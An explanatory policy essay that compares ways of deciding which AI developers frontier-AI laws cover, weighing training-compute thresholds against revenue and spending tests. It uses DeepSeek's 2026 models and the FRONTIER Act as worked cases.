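# Classifying frontier AI developers by present resources or by rate of progress

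## What it means to classify an AI developer

An AI developer is a company or other body that builds AI models, which are computer programs that get their abilities from training on data instead of from rules a programmer wrote. Many organisations do this, but governments that regulate the most advanced models have aimed their laws at a small group of them, so each law needs a test for who belongs to the group. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains one such test, and California and New York have enacted others. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for US federal policy from Americans for Responsible Innovation, counts three states with statutes of this kind.

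The tests in these laws mostly measure a company at one moment, by the computing power behind its models, its revenue, and the ability of its best model. Another approach would measure how quickly these are growing. The two approaches can pick out different companies, and they differ most over a developer that is small but growing fast.

Regulatory duties are expensive to meet, which is a reason to vary them between developers even though uniform duties would be simpler. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires developers of advanced AI to publish governance frameworks and transparency reports and to report critical safety incidents (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). This work may well be too much for a start-up of a dozen people, though a firm with a legal department can absorb it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues,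 2025), which the state's governor had requested, starts from the principle that the burden on a company should match the risk it poses and stay within its means.

It also helps that few companies can build the most capable models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the number in the United States at five to ten, and the cost of such systems at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The European Commission refers to a handful of companies under its own test. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, listed seven leading models in May 2026, each from a different developer: five American firms, France's Mistral and China's DeepSeek. A regulator can get to know seven companies but not several hundred, and Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that money would fix this, because officials who understand the technology will stay scarce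 for some time.

### Compute, FLOP and the frontier

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to improve its outputs. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is one calculation on numbers in the form computers use for decimals. Sexton compares measuring compute to counting bead movements on an abacus. The total doesn't depend on how fast the operations are done. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to reach 10^26, the threshold in California's law, while 100,000 such chips running at full speed would need about twelve days.

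The California statute that CounselStack reproduces defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. This includes the models behind chatbots but not a program that only reads X-rays. The EU's nearest term is "general-purpose AI model".

"Frontier model" has two meanings. In ordinary use it means one of the most capable models of its time. In US state law it means a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other material changes, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. Because the legal definition depends on training compute, it still covers a model that has fallen far behind newer ones and excludes a very capable model that needed less compute. A company that has trained a frontier model,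 or begun to, is a frontier developer. If it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, California treats it as a large frontier developer, with heavier duties. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) finds no agreed definition of frontier AI and records the complaint that the phrase is hype that draws attention away from harms already happening.

### What lawmakers care about and what they can measure

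Lawmakers count computing operations because more compute has tended to produce more capable models, and more capable models may do more damage. The Institute for Law & AI, in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and warns that definitions with nested proxies easily drift from their purpose.

Bommasani and colleagues treat this as a general feature of thresholds, which they describe as simple rules that give more scrutiny to whoever exceeds a set value of some quantity. US labour law exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue from certain record-keeping. US banking law treats a bank with $250 billion or more in assets as systemically important, which brings closer supervision by the Federal Reserve. A bank with $249 billion poses much the same kind of danger as one with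 $251 billion, but an accountant can check a bank's assets, and there is no agreed unit for measuring danger to the financial system.

They sort the quantities available for AI into four families, each with a precedent outside AI. The last column is based partly on their discussion of when each quantity becomes known.

| Quantity | Example for AI | Precedent | When it is known |
|---|---|---|---|
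| Property of the company | Number of employees | Partial exemption from US workplace-injury logs for firms with at most 10 employees | At any time, from company records |
| Cost of building the model | Training compute | US air-pollution permits for plants above 100 or 250 tons a year | Roughly, before training starts |
| Property of the model | Score on tests of finding software flaws | Limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products | After training |
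| Impact on the public | Number of commercial users | Extra EU scrutiny of online platforms with 45 million monthly users | After release |

The quantities closest to what lawmakers care about, in the lower rows, become known last. A company cannot follow rules about how to train a model if it learns only after release that the rules applied. Bommasani and colleagues also raise the practical concerns of whether people agree on how to measure the quantity and whether an outsider can check it. They point to an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether they were covered, and few complied.

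They advise starting with the quantity that fits the law's purpose and departing from it only when practical limits require. They are wary of general measures of company size because these can miss important developers and include irrelevant ones. DeepSeek showed that a small firm can build a highly influential model, and OpenAI and Anthropic may look small by head count, while a very large company in another industry would be covered even if it were only experimenting with AI. They would keep compute as an easy first filter, but never as the only test.

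SB 53 set out to put the working group's recommendations into effect, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The criteria for its yearly review of definitions closely follow the working group's report: early notice to the developer, simplicity, and verification by outsiders. Yet the statute identifies large developers by revenue, a general measure of company size. Using revenue is easier to defend as a way to spare start-ups than as a way to find the developers that will matter.

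### Four distinctions

A law can classify the model or the company behind it. The EU classifies models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, and it gives the provider duties for that model. Ball and Ramakrishnan would classify the company, and their sample clause covers any developer that spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They point to o1-mini, a small model OpenAI released in 2024, which could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics although it was almost certainly trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. They also point to dangers that aren't tied to a particular model, such as the theft of a valuable algorithm. They concede that a company test would miss a lot if dangerous abilities spread to firms well behind the leaders. California combines the two approaches, classifying models by compute and companies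 by revenue.

A rule can classify AI developers by level, which is what a developer has at one time, or by pace, which is how fast that is changing. Suppose an established company's largest training run has stayed at 2 × 10^26 FLOP for two years, while a newcomer's has grown from 10^24 to 5 × 10^25 in one. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover only the established company, while a rule for developers growing tenfold in a year would cover only the newcomer. Existing laws mostly use levels. Even the extra criteria that the European Commission may consider are all levels, which in Bommasani and colleagues' summary range from the number of parameters (the model's adjustable internal numbers) to energy use, test results and registered users.

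Thresholds can also be fixed or moving. The EU's 10^25 threshold is fixed until someone amends it, but the compute behind frontier models has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). At that rate, in about twenty months a threshold set at today's largest training run would be a tenth of the largest run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, uses a moving threshold in its database. It counts a model as frontier if the model was in the top five by training compute at its release. The AI Act also has a moving element, since the European Commission's *Article 3* defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.

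Thresholds can also move down. One draft of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered any model trained with enough compute to be expected to perform as well as a 10^26-FLOP model of 2024. As training methods improve, reaching that level of performance takes less compute, so the compute threshold falls even though the capability standard stays the same.

Fixed thresholds have a poor record when left alone. US export controls of the 1990s defined a supercomputer by its theoretical speed. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Theoretical speed eventually stopped working as a measure, and the Institute for Law & AI judges the controls ineffective at best for several years afterwards. The EU has given the Commission power to amend its thresholds, while California requires only a yearly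 reassessment, as the Center for Data Innovation observes.

A threshold that moves over time still tests a developer's present level, not its rate of progress. Under Epoch AI's rule, a developer whose models slip from first place to fifth still qualifies, while one that climbs from hundredth to sixth does not. A rising threshold can also delay the recognition of a fast-growing developer. For example, a developer whose training compute is a tenth of the threshold and grows tenfold a year would reach a fixed threshold in one year. If the threshold rises fourfold a year, the gap shrinks by a factor of only 2.5 each year, so the developer takes about two and a half years to reach it, and until then the test doesn't distinguish it from a developer whose compute isn't growing.

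Finally, a test can depend on what a developer has already done or on what it is expected to do. California's revenue test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, but its definition of a frontier developer includes a company that has started training and intends to use enough compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause covers both, with "has spent" for last year and "plans to spend" for this one. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition for systemic risk or of learning that its model will meet it. US air-pollution law has long included future emissions by counting what a plant has the potential to emit.

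All of these forward-looking tests still concern a level, one that the company expects to reach fairly soon. A measure of pace is usually based on two or more past readings, and it serves as a forecast only if we assume that the growth will continue.

### Future significance and two kinds of error

A developer's future significance is how much its models will matter to public safety at a stated later date, judged by their capability relative to the best models and by how widely people use them. A claim about future significance can be checked only if it specifies the developer, the date and the measure in advance. Calling a company "one to watch" can't be checked because it specifies no date or measure.

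*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) offers a reasonable measure of capability. It counts a model or system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly requires a model to outperform every other model that has been widely deployed for at least twelve months. For use, one could borrow EU platform law's threshold of 45 million monthly users. A testable claim might then be that by the end of 2028, developer X, which no law covers today, will have a model at most a year behind the best or 45 million monthly users in the EU. These thresholds are conventions, and nobody has shown that 45 million is the right number for AI. General tests also measure ability more than danger. But the claim is still useful because it can be clearly proved wrong.

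A regulator who acts on a forecast before the predicted date will sometimes be wrong too. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, calls a definition under-inclusive if it leaves out cases that need regulation and over-inclusive if it includes cases that do not. Similarly, a forecast can miss a developer that becomes significant or include one that never does.

When the law misses a developer, the public bears most of the harm. The developer has no duty to disclose its models' risks or report accidents, so people are exposed to those risks without warning, and officials lack the information they would need to notice the problem. Competitors that the law covers may also lose business to the developer it missed. If the law eventually covers that developer, these effects last as long as the delay, which is called the classification lag.

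When a rule wrongly covers a company, the burden falls first on that company, and it is heavier for smaller ones. The public bears some of it too, because, as Ball and Ramakrishnan worry, start-ups may experiment less, the market may tilt towards the biggest firms, and regulators may spend their limited expert time on companies that pose little risk.

Lowering a threshold misses fewer developers that should be covered but wrongly covers more, and raising it does the opposite. Reducing both errors at once requires a measure that predicts better. How many wrongly covered developers are tolerable depends on the consequences of being covered. SB 53 mainly requires the largest developers it covers to write down and publish what they do, without setting standards for the content. Ball and Ramakrishnan place a regime like that for nuclear power, with operating licences and continuous inspection,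 at the far end of the range. A start-up wrongly covered by a law like SB 53 would lose some weeks of staff time, but it might not survive a regime like the nuclear one.

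## Training compute as the dividing line

Two compute thresholds are now in force. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, though its developer can contest this. California, New York and Illinois set their threshold at 10^26 FLOP and add a financial test for the heavier duties.

The 10^26 figure that the states adopted comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. Companies training models above it had to notify the federal government, describe how they protected the model from theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful behaviour out of a model. Federal officials set the figure above the best models of 2023. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, knew of no model that had officially reached it by July 2024. The leaders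 have since passed it. The first model to do so in the data behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. By September 2026 the largest training run known to Epoch AI was for Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26.

### The case for counting compute

Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, made the first full argument for these thresholds. Like Bommasani and colleagues, they would use compute only as a first filter and let tests of the model itself decide which precautions it needs. Compute's weakness as a measure of danger is therefore not a strong objection to their proposal. A critic has to show that the filter lets through models that someone should have examined.

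The case for using training compute as the dividing line depends most on the premise that a model's capability increases with its training compute. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between training compute and a model's loss, which is its error at tasks such as predicting the next piece of text. Models with lower loss tend to perform better on practical tasks. Heim and Koessler concede that every link between compute and harm is imperfect.

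Some later evidence supports them. Many developers no longer publish their training compute, so Epoch AI sometimes estimates it from test scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Those models differed in compute by a factor of about fifty, so the scores were informative about compute. But Epoch AI compared only models of roughly similar efficiency, and it left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The link seems to hold among models of the same generation and kind, but a statute has to compare models across years.

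Heim and Koessler also say that compute is easy to count. This is true for the developer, who knows the size of the model and the amount of training data, but much less true for anyone else. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, which runs to about mid-2025, has 33 entries. Epoch rates nine of the estimates as high-precision and gives no figure for eight models, which it includes because of their performance and their developers' resources. Its method of inferring compute from scores would have put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25, above the EU threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24.

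Heim and Koessler argue that the companies that own the data centres can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model. This could work well for developers that rent their chips, but it works less well for Google and Meta, which train models on their own chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google, Meta and three other companies together held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

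The next premise, that a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, has held up better. Developers have to make this estimate because large runs are too expensive to leave unplanned. A regulator can therefore require good security during training, when a thief might already want the model.

Proponents of compute thresholds also argue that compute is hard to game, because a developer that cuts it to stay under a threshold ends up with a worse model. That is true if the training method stays fixed, but developers keep changing their methods.

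A compute threshold should exempt small firms, because large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips costs about $70 million for a 10^26 run and about $7 million for a 10^25 run, not counting staff or experiments. They also cite a finding that the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a 10^25 run would cost about $3.5 million by late 2026, which many start-ups can raise. The EU's 10^25 threshold is therefore becoming less effective at protecting small firms, as Heim and Koessler expected of any fixed threshold.

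### What goes into the count

Developers train a model in two stages. In pre-training, the long first stage, the model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection. Post-training then shapes how it uses what it learned. In fine-tuning, the model learns from selected examples, and in reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and adjusts according to its score on each attempt.

The EU, like California, counts the computation used for both initial training and fine-tuning. Under a recital in the AI Act (explanatory text that accompanies the binding articles), the total includes all computation intended to improve the model before release, such as fine-tuning and generating artificial training data.

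Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. They argue that the scaling laws describe pre-training, and that many companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so counting fine-tuning would require a new measurement each time. They add that post-training added little to the total, usually about 1% of pre-training compute. The largest figure they knew of was about 14%, apart from one small robotics model.

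By some estimates, however, post-training can improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would. If so, post-training produces much of the improvement with a small share of the operations. The EU and California include those operations in the total, but this doesn't solve the problem, because the law counts all operations equally even though one used for post-training can add far more capability than one used for pre-training.

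### How the link to capability weakens

Better algorithms are the most familiar reason a given amount of compute now produces a more capable model. *DeepSeek-V4*, a 2026 technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, contains an example. After pre-training, the company's 284-billion-parameter V4-Flash model beat the older V3.2 on most of the company's internal tests. V3.2 has 685 billion parameters, according to The Decoder.

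Distillation is a second route, in which a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can learn in a short training run what the teacher learned in a long one. If the teacher belongs to another company, the student's compute total does not include the teacher's training. The EU would count the computation used to generate the teacher's outputs, but that is small compared with the computation used to train the teacher.

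A developer can also replace some training compute with computation used when the model answers. A reasoning model may write thousands of words of working before it replies, and none of this counts as training compute. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) includes something close to a controlled comparison. The smaller V4-Flash used about a quarter of the pre-training compute of the larger V4-Pro, but achieved comparable results on reasoning tasks when allowed to think for longer. It still did worse on tests of knowledge, since longer thinking can't supply facts that the model never learned, and on the most complex tasks involving tools.

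Heim and Koessler anticipated much of this. They expected the link to loosen gradually, and they doubted that post-training would let a model catch up with one that had orders of magnitude more pre-training. They may be right, but the EU and state thresholds are only one order of magnitude apart. Even a fivefold gain from post-training, the low end of the range they cite, covers about 70% of that distance on a logarithmic scale. Gains much smaller than the ones they doubted can therefore determine whether a threshold covers the right models.

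### DeepSeek as the hard case

DeepSeek is a start-up in Hangzhou that lets anyone download its models. Its reasoning model R1, which drew worldwide attention in January 2025, was made by further post-training an existing model, V3. Epoch AI's list of 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, compiled some months later, includes no DeepSeek models, though it includes one from the oil company Aramco and two from the start-up Inflection.

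DeepSeek has published enough about its 2026 models to allow a fair estimate of their training compute. DeepSeek's models use only a fraction of their parameters, called the active parameters, to process each token, which is a word or fragment of a word. Pre-training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per token for each active parameter, two to process the token and four to calculate corrections to the parameters. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, so pre-training took about 6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12), or 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The figures for V4.1-Flash come from The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*.

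| Model | First release | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated pre-training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Pro | April 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| V4-Flash | April 2026 | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 8 billion when reading, 16 billion when writing | 45 trillion | 2.2 to 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

Before post-training, V4-Pro's estimated compute is 3% below the EU threshold of 10^25, so post-training would need to add only about 3% to reach it. DeepSeek's post-training was elaborate. The company trained a separate specialist model for each field, such as mathematics or coding, and then distilled the specialists into one. The formula also omits some of the computation used to relate distant parts of a text to each other. V4-Pro may therefore well be above 10^25, but these figures can't settle it. Heim and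 Koessler thought the exact method of counting was not critical, since frontier compute grows about fourfold a year, but for V4-Pro the method determines whether the model crosses the EU threshold. The method matters much less for California's threshold of 10^26, because V4-Pro's pre-training used less than a tenth of that amount.

DeepSeek reported that its model was three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning at release. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran its own tests and estimated a lag of about eight months, which put the model level with OpenAI's GPT-5. CAISI's figure is better because DeepSeek's choice of tests made the model look stronger, while CAISI fixed its list of nine tests in advance and included two with tasks that weren't public.

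The gap between V4-Pro and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 also varied by subject in CAISI's tests. Both models scored 96% on one mathematics contest, and V4-Pro scored 90% to GPT-5.5's 96% on a set of hard science questions. V4-Pro was further behind on hacking challenges, with 32% to GPT-5.5's 71%, and on a private software engineering test, with 44% to 78%. A defender of compute thresholds could fairly reply that the low-compute model was weakest at hacking, one of the abilities lawmakers worry about most.

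Still, eight months is within the one-year limit that *Frontier AI Auditing* uses to define a frontier model, so V4-Pro qualified, with about a fiftieth of the compute of the largest known training run. The threshold of 10^26 operations therefore missed a model that deserved scrutiny for California's purposes.

DeepSeek's later releases make the mismatch worse. In July 2026 it released an update of V4-Flash that *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, a newsletter article, describes as a fine-tune. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, scored the update at 50 on its index of general ability, ten points above the April version and six above V4-Pro, which had used nearly four times as much pre-training compute. From then until an improved V4-Pro regained a narrow lead in August, ranking the two models by pre-training compute would have put them in the wrong order.

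V4.1-Flash followed in September. DeepSeek says it outperforms V4-Pro and credits new pre-training methods and larger-scale reinforcement learning. The model would reach 10^25 FLOP only if post-training used at least 1.3 times as much compute as pre-training, far above the 14% that Heim and Koessler recorded in 2024. An October update scored 77 on a software development test, against 74 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 73 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek unveils faster, cheaper AI model, with improved performance*. DeepSeek reported these scores itself, and CAISI's experience with V4-Pro is a reason to discount them. Even with a large discount, DeepSeek's models became more capable during 2026 while their estimated pre-training compute fell.

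Compute still matters to DeepSeek. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model* reports a five-hour outage in October that some experts attributed to a shortage of computing resources. But the thresholds don't cover this kind of compute, which is used to serve customers.

### How many models the thresholds will cover

A fixed threshold also becomes too broad as compute gets cheaper, because more and more models pass it, including ones that are no longer near the best. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) tried to forecast how many models will pass such thresholds.

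They began with all the computation that AI uses worldwide and assumed that it would grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. Then they divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023, when roughly 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest. They ran the calculation a thousand times with varied assumptions. The table shows the median result for each year, with 90% intervals in brackets.

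| By the end of | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Epoch AI's newest count, 33 models up to mid-2025, fits Kumar and Manning's forecast. Their model gives 23 for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025, and the halfway point is 34. This isn't much of a test, because about 30 such models were already public when Kumar and Manning wrote in April 2025. Epoch AI also found 22 models that it thought were probably below 10^25 but couldn't rule out, so the true number could have been as high as 55. Kumar and Manning's intervals also contain the actual counts for 2020 to 2023, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because they fitted the model to data from those years.

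In May 2025, Epoch AI forecast that about 30 models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its pessimistic scenario for AI investment and 80 in its optimistic one. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for nearly the same date is 24. This agreement gives only limited support to either forecast, since both extrapolate from the same Epoch AI database, which omits unannounced models.

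These are counts of models, but a regulator deals with companies. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list come from twelve developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19. If the ratio of models to developers stayed the same, 165 models would come from about 60 developers. This estimate is rough. Kumar and Manning point out that some of the models may never be offered in Europe, while firms that modify other people's models could add to the total. But 60 is still many more than the handful the European Commission has in mind.

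### A threshold tied to the largest run

Kumar and Manning instead propose setting the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. For example, a regulator could identify the largest run every three months and cover any new model that used at least a tenth as much compute. Developers would know the threshold for the coming quarter, and it would rise as the leaders trained bigger models.

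If the threshold covered only models trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest, the number of new models covered each year would stop growing. The median forecast is 14 to 16 a year, with no upward trend through 2028. Individual years could differ widely. The 90% intervals run from 6 to 35, and the actual count ranged from 7 to 19 between 2020 and 2023. A regulator could plan its staffing around these numbers. Small firms would also benefit, because cheaper compute alone would no longer bring them within the law.

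This approach is difficult to apply because someone has to know which training run is the largest. In September 2026, Epoch AI still identified it as Grok 4's, from July 2025, although it estimates that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year. Either growth had stopped or, more plausibly, developers had trained larger models without disclosing how much compute they used. A regulator could demand the figures from companies within its jurisdiction, but it would have to guess the rest.

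Kumar and Manning also raise, but do not answer, the question of whether a model's danger depends on how much compute it used or on how much it used compared with the leaders. Suppose the largest run went from 5 × 10^26 to 5 × 10^27 FLOP. The cut-off would rise from 5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26, and a new model at 10^26 would be exempt from duties that applied to an identical model the quarter before. If the worry is that a model could help someone build a weapon, the two models are equally worrying. A relative cut-off makes more sense if the worry is about unfamiliar abilities, which are most likely to appear first in the largest models, or if society's defences improve as the technology spreads.

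Heim and Koessler give reasons to raise or lower a compute threshold. Raising it would be justified if experience showed that models above it are harmless, while better algorithms are a reason to lower it, as in the SB 1047 draft. A cut-off tied to the largest training run so far can't be lowered, because it only changes when a larger run takes place.

DeepSeek's V4-Pro may be just above the EU's present threshold, but it would be clearly below the new one. With Grok 4 as the reference, the cut-off would be 5 × 10^25, about five times V4-Pro's pre-training compute. Kumar and Manning also considered a wider band that reaches down to about a thirtieth of the largest run, or 1.6 × 10^25, but V4-Pro's pre-training would still fall short.

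## Revenue and development spending as the dividing line

A model can stay below a compute threshold and still come close to the frontier, as DeepSeek's V4-Pro did. Ball and Ramakrishnan used earlier examples of this to argue for entity-based regulation, which would classify companies by their spending instead of models by their compute, and would regulate a company's risky activities as a whole.

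### The case for regulating the company

US law already regulates some industries by product and others by institution. Drug regulators approve individual products, because developing a drug takes years and the maker can rarely make it more dangerous after shipping it. Bank regulators supervise the institution, because a lapse in a bank's procedures can quickly turn a safe product into a risky one. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks. A developer keeps changing its models after release, and people keep finding new ways to attack them.

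They also list questions that any compute statute would have to answer. If a training run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, does the repeated work count twice? If a model keeps learning while it serves customers, is all of that training? If a covered model invents a better design and the developer uses it to train a much smaller model, does the law cover the smaller one too? Each question has several defensible answers, and two states could choose different ones, leaving the same model covered in one state and exempt in the other.

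A law about companies also has less need to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune and combine their models, and under a model-based law each change raises the question of whether new disclosures are due. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities it has found, with extra reports when it makes a big decision in between. The reports would cover models that the public never sees, such as one that a developer uses privately to trade on financial markets.

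Much of this argument, though, concerns what a covered company must do, and a law could impose the same duties while using compute to decide who is covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that such a hybrid could be a sensible intermediate step. The case for using spending as the trigger is narrower. They expect the leading companies and their budgets to change more slowly than the models, so legislators would have to revise a spending threshold less often. A high threshold also reliably exempts start-ups, and it avoids rewarding developers for not looking for dangerous capabilities, as a trigger based on those capabilities would.

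Spending, like compute, is an input, but it covers more. It includes researchers' salaries and failed experiments, so a spending threshold would cover a developer that put a billion dollars into better algorithms and then trained a small model with them. It would miss a developer that reached the frontier cheaply. Spending is also harder for outsiders to estimate. They can work out V4-Pro's approximate training compute from the figures DeepSeek published, but there is no similar formula for DeepSeek's research budget.

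Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if dangerous abilities did spread to companies well behind the leaders, the leaders would still pose risks of their own. They suggest that a second set of company rules might work if there were few followers. If there were many, Ball and Ramakrishnan would want heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, but they admit they have no very good answer about how to regulate the followers.

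### The tests compared

Legislators have mostly chosen revenue as the dividing line. During SB 53's passage, California's legislature raised the revenue threshold for a large frontier developer from $100 million to $500 million. Most of the law's duties apply only above that threshold, according to Latham & Watkins's *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 instead covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for training frontier models, but amendments in March 2026 replaced this with California's revenue test. Illinois adopted the same test in SB 315. A Utah bill with a $500 million threshold died in the state senate after the White House objected, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

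In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft in June 2026 that also used revenue, setting the line for large developers at $500 million, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced a separate safety bill, H.R. 9925. This bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), instead combines revenue with "AI-related development expenditures" and creates a third tier for very large developers. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, proposed another test in a June 2026 policy framework.

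| Test | Revenue | Development spending | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | Over $500 million | Not used | Preceding calendar year |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" | Over $50 million | **and** at least $1 billion | Preceding 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" | Over $5 billion | **and** at least $10 billion | Preceding 36 months |
| Anthropic's framework | $500 million from AI | **or** $1 billion | One year |
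| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause | Not used | Over $1 billion | Last calendar year, or planned for this one |

The state laws and the FRONTIER Act apply these tests only to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause has no such condition. The FRONTIER Act's spending threshold for a large developer is a billion dollars over 36 months, or about $333 million a year, which is a third of Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold.

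The bill's tiers are cumulative, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new frontier model when deploying it and tell the government about critical safety incidents. A large developer would also have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, pay for a yearly independent audit, and register with a new official in the Commerce Department. A very large developer would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation to continuously assess whether its precautions are good enough.

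The bill has not advanced since its introduction on 23 July 2026, when the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and, for some provisions, the Science Committee. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending there with six sponsors. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan instead began rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. Trahan's new summary, dated 19 November, describes a version that would let more protective state laws survive, though Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the full text is not yet public. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will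 have to reintroduce it, perhaps with different thresholds.

### What "and" does

A test that requires a company to exceed both a revenue threshold and a development spending threshold can never cover more companies than either threshold would alone, while a test that requires exceeding either one can never cover fewer. Requiring both means the law covers fewer companies by mistake but misses more that it should cover. It also makes the law easier to avoid, because a company only has to stay under one threshold instead of both.

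Three hypothetical companies have each begun training a frontier model, and their finances have not changed for three years. Laboratory A has no revenue and spends $600 million a year on development. Laboratory B also has no revenue and spends $1.2 billion a year. Company C earns $600 million a year from AI products and spends $200 million a year on development.

| Test | Laboratory A | Laboratory B | Company C |
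|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | Not large | Not large | Large |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" | Not large | Not large | Not large |
| The same amounts joined by "or" | Large | Large | Large |
| Anthropic's framework | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |

The FRONTIER Act would place none of the three in its large tier. Joining its revenue and spending tests with "or" instead of "and" would bring in all three, but also any frontier developer that earned more than about $17 million a year ($50 million over 36 months), many of which would be start-ups. A low revenue threshold is tolerable only if developers must also meet a spending test. Anthropic's framework can use "or" because both of its thresholds are high.

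### The laboratory without revenue

Laboratories A and B have real counterparts. Ilya Sutskever, formerly chief scientist of OpenAI, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, planning to release no product until it had built superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Press reports in April 2025 put its total funding at about $3 billion, which would pay for five years at laboratory A's rate of spending or two and a half at laboratory B's. Renting the chips for a 10^26 run would cost about $70 million by Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate, a small part of that funding.

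A laboratory like this, with $3 billion raised and no sales, would not be large under the state laws unless it had a high-earning affiliate. It would come under Anthropic's framework or Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause only in a year when it spent about a third of that money. If it spent $750 million a year for four years, none of these tests would cover it, and neither would the FRONTIER Act's large tier, which also requires revenue. The test that New York abandoned would have worked better here, because a company can spend $100 million on training compute without selling anything.

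The June draft in Congress counted a company as a frontier developer only if its revenue exceeded $50 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A laboratory without sales would therefore have had none of the duties the draft placed on frontier developers. The July bill moved the threshold to the large tier, so such a laboratory would have the basic duties.

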